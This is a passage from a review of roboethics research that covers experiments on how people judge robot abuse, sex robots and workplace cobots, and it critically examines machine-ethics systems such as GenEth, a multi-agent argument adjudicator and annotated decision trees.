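Bartneck and Keijsers write that participants considered mistreating a robot "to be as immoral as abusing a human", but their non-significant result can't establish that, because the data may also be compatible with a real difference. Calculated from the published averages and their spread, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from viewers being about 0.1 points harsher on the abuse of the robot to almost 0.4 points more lenient. The lenient end is about half the size of the gap for fighting back, which Bartneck and Keijsers treat as an important finding.

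An equivalence test would have suited the claim better. The researchers would first choose the smallest difference that matters, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. These data would pass with a threshold of half a point but not with a threshold of a quarter of a point.

The exclusions also narrowed the gap, which was 0.20 points and closer to significance with everyone included. The excluded people had a weaker tendency to see human qualities in animals and natural things, so they may have been less bothered by the abuse of a robot. Of the 34 people who found the footage unrealistic, 23 had watched the human version, perhaps because the actor moved stiffly to imitate a robot. If some of the remaining viewers also suspected that he was only acting, they may have judged the abuse of him too leniently, which would hide a real difference. The scale was also rather blunt, since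 few people would call kicking someone "suggested", "called for" or "required".

Still, viewers clearly disapproved of abusing the robot, and any difference between the victims was probably small compared with that disapproval.

### Earlier and later experiments on abuse

Bartneck had earlier reached almost the opposite conclusion. *Exploring the Abuse of Robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) adapted Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a learner, who was an actor and received none. In the new version, 20 students and employees of the Technical University of Eindhoven taught word pairs to a robot that shook its arms and begged them to stop. All 20 went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40 per cent in the version of Milgram's experiment that the study copied. Bartneck and Hu concluded that people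 have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing humans. *Robot Abuse* (Bartneck, Rosalia and colleagues, 2005) had apparently already reported this experiment, so the two papers should not count as separate evidence.

Bartneck and Hu compared their 20 participants with figures Milgram had published decades earlier, instead of running their own trials with a human victim. Differences in time, place and recruitment could therefore explain part of the gap. Because every participant reached the maximum, the researchers also couldn't tell how much further people would have gone.

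Bartneck and Hu measured what people do under orders, while Bartneck and Keijsers measured what people approve of. The two can differ. In Bartneck and Hu's second experiment, 25 students were told to "kill" a small crawling robot with a hammer. They did it, but some protested that "the robot is innocent" or "This is inhumane!" Students hit the robot about three times as often when it was bad at following a light as when it was good at it. However, the groups were small, and a camera fault left little evidence of how long students hesitated.

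People may treat robots differently when they can easily avoid mistreating them. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes an experiment from Wieringa's doctoral research at Radboud University, in which participants could either do a boring task or shake a robot. Most were happy to shake a silent robot, but they chose the boring task when the robot made pitiful sounds. Bartneck and Hu's robot pleaded too, but an experimenter urged their participants on.

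In *Robots Need the Ability to Navigate Abusive Interactions* (2022), Garcia Goo, Winkle and colleagues compared how people react to the abuse of humans and robots. Each of 417 viewers watched one of four 11-second videos in which a man pushes the victim against a table, then suffocates them with a plastic bag and a rope. The victim was a man, a woman, or a humanoid NAO robot presented as male or female. Viewers reported less distress, empathy and sympathy when the victim was a robot. Men, but not other viewers, were also more likely to find the abuse funny when the victim was a robot.

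This does not really contradict Bartneck and Keijsers, because the later study measured feelings rather than moral acceptability. Its empathy questions were about whether the victim seemed to be in pain, frightened or suffering. A viewer who gave a low score may think that a NAO cannot suffer but can still find the man's behavior unacceptable. The type of abuse may also matter, since a kick can knock over a robot as well as a human, but a robot does not breathe and so cannot be suffocated. Garcia Goo and colleagues also had more than three times as many viewers, which made a small difference easier to detect.

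No direct replication of the matched comparison seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest recent work is two papers that apparently use the same 201 viewers, each of whom watched people mistreat one of three robots. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, found average anger of 3.04 for a spider-like robot, 4.19 for a two-legged one and 4.12 for a full humanoid. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, studied moral views. Among viewers who gave relatively more weight to tradition, authority and group loyalty, about 40 per cent of those who saw either of the two more humanlike robots supported some protection for robots. Those who saw the spider-like robot generally regarded it as property.

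Neither paper includes a human victim, and the abuse differs between the videos. Someone tears off the spider's legs one by one, whereas people laugh as they kick and push the other robots. The laughter, as well as the robot's shape, may have made viewers angry. Bartneck and Keijsers avoided this problem by using identical scenes. In *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) test Sparrow's hypothesis that cruelty to a robot can reveal a vice, but kindness to one does not reveal a virtue.

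### Disgust and sex with androids

For *Moral psychology of sex robots* (2020), Koverola, Drosinou and colleagues asked visitors to two Helsinki libraries to read a short story set in 2035, in which someone on a work trip pays for sex in a brothel. The first study had 172 participants and the second had 260. In both, the researchers varied whether the client was married and whether the sex worker was a human or a robot. In the second, they also varied the client's gender. Participants rated how strongly they condemned the client's actions, the purchase and the client's character.

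Readers condemned clients less for choosing a robot instead of a human, and the difference was much larger when the client was married. In the second study, choosing a robot lowered condemnation of a married client's actions by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about a quarter of a point for a single client. Many readers may have seen sex with a robot as a milder form of infidelity.

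People who were more prone to pathogen disgust, which is disgust at possible sources of infection, were harsher only when a married client paid a human for sex. Each extra point on the disgust scale went with about 0.3 points more condemnation of that client's character. This finding is narrower than the subtitle's claim that pathogen disgust "is associated with interhuman sex but not interandroid sex". It also needs replication, because it came from an exploratory analysis with many possible combinations, and the evidence that disgust worked differently for humans and robots was borderline for judgments of character (p = 0.06) and somewhat stronger for judgments of the purchase (p = 0.02). Sexual disgust went with harsher judgments whether the sex worker was a human or a robot.

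Readers of the story learned that robots in 2035 still lacked any consciousness. Those who accepted this had no reason to think the client wronged the robot, so any condemnation was presumably about the client, the spouse or paid sex in general. Atlas's viewers had no such information, so their disapproval is harder to interpret.

### Including a robot in a game

Roselli, Ciardo and Wykowska (2022), in *Social inclusion of robots depends on the way a robot is presented*, measured behavior instead of opinions. Participants believed they were playing an online ball-tossing game with another person and iCub, a childlike humanoid robot, but a computer controlled both. After two early throws, the other "person" stopped passing to iCub, so participants could choose whether to bring it back into the game. They made 100 throws, watched one of two 40-second videos and then made another 100. One video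 showed iCub acting with an apparent goal, and the other showed people mounting it on its platform and calibrating it.

Roselli and colleagues expected the goal-directed video to make people include iCub more. Among the 147 participants they analyzed, however, the share of throws to iCub rose significantly only after the mechanical video, from 52.2 to 58 per cent. The rise after the goal-directed video, from 51.8 to 55.7 per cent, was not significant. Technical education made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people may be more willing to interact with a robot when it matches what they expect of a machine.

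The presentation had a small effect. The two increases differ by 1.9 percentage points, about two throws in a hundred. The analysis also seems to assume that the video changed everyone's behavior by a similar amount. If people's reactions varied a lot, as the wider spread of scores after the videos suggests, the result is less certain than its p-value of 0.007 implies. In *A Study on Social Inclusion of Humanoid Robots*, Roselli (2024) later adapted the game so that people play with a physical iCub, which better tests how they treat a robot in the same room. But people can throw a robot the ball without believing that it can be wronged.

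### Collaborative robots in Danish companies

Jamie Wallace's field study in Paladyn's 2021 roboethics collection is about people who have to work with robots. Between June and December 2019, Wallace visited 15 Danish companies that were introducing collaborative robots, or "cobots", which are light and slow enough to work near people without a cage. Wallace looked at the production lines and interviewed staff about how they had bought the robots and got them to work. None of the 28 cobots in the study interacted directly with a person while operating, although manufacturers advertise cobots as partners for workers.

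Many of the ethical problems appeared only after a company had started introducing cobots. Two companies tried to have a cobot hold steel parts in a bending machine, and one succeeded. The other gave up after six months, after discovering that its operator jiggled each part almost imperceptibly just before the bend. Neither the operator nor the managers had known about this skill when the company planned to replace it.

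Companies also differed in what they accepted as safe. One measured the force of every collision it could imagine, while another reasoned that workers bump into hard objects anyway and accepted a similar risk from the robot. Running a cobot faster could make it profitable, but it might then need barriers, which took up floor space and removed much of the reason for buying a cobot.

Some workers were mainly concerned about what would be left of their job. A skilled welder told his managers that he would quit if he had to work alongside a cobot. A manager presented him as a special case, but Wallace had seen how carefully he worked and found his reaction understandable. Operators elsewhere became responsible for filling the robot's trays and watching for faults, and some of them answered "do I really have to do that!" when managers asked them to take this on.

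A questionnaire could have measured how satisfied these workers were, but its author would have had to choose the questions in advance and would not have thought to ask about jiggling steel. A single rating would also not show how a company's reasons changed during a project. For example, managers who had wanted to save labor came to value the flexibility of their human workers.

Most of Wallace's evidence comes from interviews on company premises, where workers may have been careful about criticizing their employers, and only one company had follow-up interviews. A sample of fifteen companies chosen for their variety can show what kinds of problems occur, but not how common each one is.

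The four Paladyn studies are about how people judge or behave, so they cannot show whether robots have moral status. They also do not test the second premise of the indirect argument, because none of the researchers checked whether abusing a robot changed how someone later treated humans. Even if viewers had rated the abuse of Atlas and the abuse of the actor identically, Müller could still ask whether Atlas was conscious, and the viewers would know no more about that than he does. The ratings matter more to the relational approach, which bases a robot's standing on how people relate to it, but its defenders would have to decide whose reactions count and whether a robot loses standing when it hits back.

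## Programs that make ethical decisions

Paladyn has also published papers on how a robot should choose what to do. GenEth is the best tested of the systems they describe. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, developed it. An ethicist gives GenEth examples of a dilemma and the right action in each, and the program looks for a general rule that fits them all. A robot can then use the rule to choose between actions.

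Anderson and Anderson (2014) first described the program in *GenEth*, a nine-page conference paper. Paladyn published a longer, 21-page account in November 2018. The same year, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) reported using the method in a simulated and a real robot for elderly care.

### Turning a dilemma into numbers

The Andersons follow the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, any of which can give way to a stronger one in a particular situation. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Leigh Anderson therefore rejects Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which rank a robot's duties in a fixed order.

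An ethicist using GenEth starts by naming the features that matter morally in a dilemma, such as harm or respect for autonomy. Each feature gives rise to a duty to minimize or maximize it. The ethicist then scores how strongly each possible action satisfies or violates each duty, using positive whole numbers for satisfaction and negative ones for violation.

The Andersons' main example is a car that can take control from its driver. In one case, the driver is speeding to get a passenger to a hospital, and the car's GPS shows a hospital as the destination. They score the two options like this:

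| Duty | Take control | Leave the driver in control | Difference (leave minus take) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent collisions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in lane | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect the driver's autonomy | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Keep to the speed limit | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Prevent imminent harm to people | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The ethicist judges that the car should leave the driver in control. GenEth stores the differences in the last column as a positive case, in which the first action is better. It also reverses every sign to make a negative case, in which the first action is worse.

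### Learning the rule

Inductive logic programming is a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules. The programmer supplies examples where a relation holds and examples where it does not, and the program searches for a rule that covers all of the first and none of the second. According to *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), two earlier systems, MedEthEx for medical dilemmas and EthEl for reminding patients to take their medicine, learned the same relation as GenEth, which is that one action is ethically preferable to another.

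GenEth's rule consists of clauses, each of which sets minimum values for the differences between two actions. One action is preferable to the other if the differences meet every minimum in at least one clause. The program starts with minimums so low that the rule covers every case, positive or negative. It raises them until the rule no longer covers any negative case. If this also excludes a positive case, GenEth adds another clause to cover it.

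In the Andersons' first case, the driver avoids an object by moving into a clear lane, and the car should not interfere. The two options differ only on autonomy, so the first rule is that the better action may be at most 1 point worse on autonomy. In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane for no visible reason. The car should take over because this is 2 points better on staying in lane, even though it is 2 points worse on autonomy. The first rule gives the wrong answer, so GenEth tightens it and adds a clause for actions that do better on staying in lane.

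After six cases, the rule has five clauses. Action A is preferable to action B if any of these is true:

1. A is at least 1 point better on staying in lane.
2. A is at least 1 point better on preventing collisions.
3. A is at least 1 point better on preventing imminent harm.
4. A is at least 1 point better on keeping to the speed limit and at most 1 point worse on preventing harm.
5. A is at most 1 point worse on each of staying in lane, respecting autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm.

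In the hospital case, leaving the driver in control is 2 points better on preventing harm, so it meets the third clause. Taking control is 2 points better on the speed limit but 2 points worse on preventing harm, so it fails the fourth clause, and it meets none of the others. In another of the six cases, the driver is going far too fast for no apparent reason. Taking control is 4 points better on the speed limit and no worse on preventing harm, so it meets the fourth clause and the car should take over. GenEth derived the exception for emergencies from the examples, so nobody had to write it.

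The Andersons had already proved that a sum of duty scores with fixed weights cannot capture how duties interact. They chose inductive logic programming partly for this reason, and also because it can work with few examples and people can read its rules. A robot could justify a decision by citing the clause it used and the cases behind that clause. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes such explanations, in which GenEth reports how two options compared on each feature and then refers to the rule.

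### The Ethical Turing Test

Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by seeing whether it could pass for a human in conversation. The Andersons' Ethical Turing Test instead checks whether a machine chooses the same actions as ethicists. The Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medicine, asking patients to reconsider refusing treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 matched GenEth's, or about 88 per cent.

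One of the five was the project's ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four disagreed with it three, three, four and seven times, so they agreed with it 95 times out of 112, or about 85 per cent. That is still far better than the 50 per cent a program would get by guessing between two actions.

However, 17 of the 28 questions were cases from which GenEth had learned its rules. The rules fit those cases by design, so these questions tested only whether other ethicists agreed with the original verdicts. The other 11 tested whether the rules worked on new cases. The 88 per cent figure combines both kinds of question.

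A majority of the ethicists agreed with GenEth on each of the 28 questions. They disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment. The Andersons reply that people are unlikely to leave such a sensitive decision to a machine. They also expected agreement to rise if they reworded the questions to make the relevant features clearer. It probably would, but partly because the ethicists would have less to work out for themselves.

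### Does agreement make a rule right?

The Andersons think people agree more readily about how machines should treat humans than about how humans should treat each other. They would not let machines decide matters on which ethicists genuinely disagree. This is a sensible policy for a robot that dispenses medication.

A program's agreement with ethicists does not make their consensus correct. Doctors once widely agreed that they should hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient, and a program trained on their verdicts would have learned to give autonomy too little weight. Its rule would still have closely matched the verdicts of other doctors of the same generation. Susan Leigh Anderson says that machines should do better than imitate human behavior, but GenEth can improve on ethicists mainly by showing them where their verdicts conflict.

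This is also the Andersons' answer to who chooses the features. GenEth starts with no features, and the ethicist adds them as the cases require. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist must change a verdict, add a feature that distinguishes the cases, or use a finer scale. In the driving example, a case with a bale of hay on the road and another vehicle close behind required a wider range of scores for collisions and harm.

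A missing feature does not always produce a contradiction. For example, if the ethicists never thought about the passengers' wishes, they could still agree on every case, and GenEth would not prompt them to add those wishes as a feature.

Using GenEth as his example, Marcus Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that even people who agree on a moral principle disagree about what its words mean. If programmers fix the meaning of "harm" strictly, a machine will apply it even where people would make an exception. If they leave the meaning flexible, the machine may find loopholes. If it learns the meaning from human behavior, it may learn human failings too. Arvan proposes that machines simulate possible pasts and futures and negotiate the meaning with people, as he thinks humans do.

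In GenEth, this problem arises when someone assigns the scores. The hospital case favors the driver only because a GPS destination counts as evidence of an emergency, but a nurse late for a shift would have the same destination. The Andersons leave such judgments to other parts of the robot, which would have to estimate the scores from its sensors and allow for uncertainty. If those estimates were wrong, even a perfect rule would give bad results.

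### A case that the rule cannot settle

The Andersons call GenEth's verdicts on new cases provisional and say that six examples cannot cover every situation a car might encounter. Suppose, for example, that a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the car could take control and hold the lane. On the Andersons' scale, taking control might be 2 points better on staying in lane, 2 points worse on autonomy and 4 points worse on preventing harm.

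Taking control is preferable under the first clause, which depends only on the lane, but leaving the driver in control is preferable under the third, because that prevents harm. Each action therefore counts as better than the other, so they tie. Most ethicists would quickly decide that the car should not steer back towards the pedestrian.

The rule fails because staying in lane doesn't conflict with preventing harm in any of the six cases. Adding the pedestrian case as a seventh would force GenEth to add a limit on harm to the first clause. The program can also suggest what type of case might refine a rule, so an ethicist may find such gaps before anyone uses the rule in a car. But fitting all the training cases is not evidence that a rule has no gaps.

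### Conflicting reports about a building

GenEth takes the facts of a case as given and learns the principle. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, Paladyn, 2021) describes an "adjudicator", a program that starts from a fixed principle and tries to establish the facts. It receives reports from other artificial agents, which may contradict one another, and recommends what humans should do.

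In their example, a NATO squad has intelligence that terrorists are using an old hospital building to prepare an attack. Civilians may also be inside, so the squad wants to know whether it may destroy the building. The adjudicator applies the traditional doctrine of double effect, which permits an action with both good and bad effects if the action is not forbidden in itself, the good sufficiently outweighs the bad, the agent intends only the good effects, and the bad effects are not the means to the good ones.

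Bringsjord and his co-authors treat everything except the balance of good and bad as settled. That balance depends on whether the building contains people planning an attack and no civilians. The adjudicator has to decide whether this condition holds, and it grades its own belief by strength:

- At level 1, at least one other agent believes the claim.
- At level 2, believing the claim is more reasonable than withholding judgment.
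- At level 3, believing it is more reasonable than believing the opposite.
- At level 4, every agent believes it.

Other things being equal, a belief is more reasonable than another if more agents hold it. The reports arrive in this order:

| Report | What it implies about the condition | Strength of the belief that the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| A high-altitude drone detects nobody inside | It fails | Level 3 |
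| A faulty low-altitude drone reports someone both inside and not inside | No judgment | Level 2 |
| Wall-penetrating radar detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon | It holds | Level 1 |
| The repaired drone looks through a window and sees civilians with a car engine | It fails | Level 3 |

The adjudicator ends with a level 3 belief that the condition fails, so the squad should not destroy the building. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a program that accepted the faulty drone's report could prove anything. The adjudicator avoids this by treating the report as a failure to reach a judgment.

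The final count is less convincing. Two drones support the conclusion that the condition fails, but one found nobody and the other found civilians, so they cannot both be right. The best reason to spare the building is the view through the window, regardless of how many other agents agree. The published levels also don't quite follow from counting, since a strict count would already give level 1 when one drone favored believing and the other favored withholding belief.

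In reply to objections, Bringsjord and colleagues explain that the agents must supply arguments and that the adjudicator may disregard a report if another agent has a stronger argument against it. Each step of an argument must follow an inference rule that a computer can check. Comparing arguments would be a better way to resolve the disagreement about the building, but the example mostly records which side each agent is on and does not show how the adjudicator would compare the radar's evidence with the drone's.

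Bringsjord and his co-authors give the same reply to a challenge based on Arrow's impossibility theorem. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual preferences into a group ranking can meet a few reasonable conditions unless one individual acts as a dictator. They reply that their agents provide arguments as well as preferences, and that the adjudicator is in any case something like a "philosopher king". This avoids the theorem, but the outcome then depends on how well the adjudicator judges arguments.

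The scenario also doesn't require the squad to decide at the hardest moment, just after the radar report. At that point, one agent would have supported bombing, one would have opposed it, and a third would have made no judgment. The squad could default to not bombing unless every condition is established, which fits the doctrine, but the default would then decide the matter.

Most of the system had not been built in 2021. The researchers had implemented part of the reasoning in ShadowProver, a program that searches for logical proofs, but had not finished integrating it into a robot's operating system. They assumed that the drones and radar could turn what they sensed into accurate logical statements, though they admit that perception was far from good enough. They want humans to be able to formally verify that the machine will always follow its ethical theory. Even with that verification,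 the machine could reason correctly from a false report and lead the squad to bomb civilians.

### Machines that spare animals

A much simpler approach is for designers to write out every decision. *Towards animal-friendly machines* (Bendel, 2018) describes designs and prototypes meant to protect animals, including a robot vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds, from the School of Business FHNW in Switzerland. The paper appeared in the same roboethics collection as GenEth.

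Each machine has an annotated decision tree, a method that Oliver Bendel had introduced in *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines*. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether an animal is in the way, that ends in an action. The annotations give the designers' ethical assumptions or reasons. Anyone who disagrees with a machine's behavior can find the branch that caused it and the reason for that branch, which is harder with a machine-learning system.

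The method suits machines with few choices. A vacuum cleaner may need only to recognize a ladybird and stop, but a car would need so many branches that its designers would probably miss some. Designers also have to decide what matters, as GenEth's ethicists do. A decision tree that protects ladybirds but not spiders would reflect somebody's preference, and writing down the reason would at least let others object to it.

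### Machine ethics with language models

In 2021, Michael Anderson doubted that anyone could guarantee ethical behavior from systems that learn in opaque ways from unvetted data. Much machine ethics research now concerns large language models, which learn largely in that way. Researchers often study these models by asking them questions. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to describe their moral reasoning and then gave them dilemmas, such as whether a man should save his wife by stealing a drug he cannot afford.

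Other researchers train models to argue better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind trained a small model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels and rewarded it for arguments that the model itself judged to be good. After training, reversing the order of the options in ambiguous test dilemmas changed the model's verdict 6.6 per cent of the time, down from 14.3 per cent. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent, and its verdicts favoured the narrator almost as often as before.

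In that study, a logic solver checked that the two duties in each training dilemma could not both be met, while the model made the decisions. Some researchers still rely on explicit rules for the decisions themselves. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) develops explicit models of ethical decisions that people can check formally, and it discusses the Andersons' Ethical Turing Test among earlier ways of evaluating such machines.
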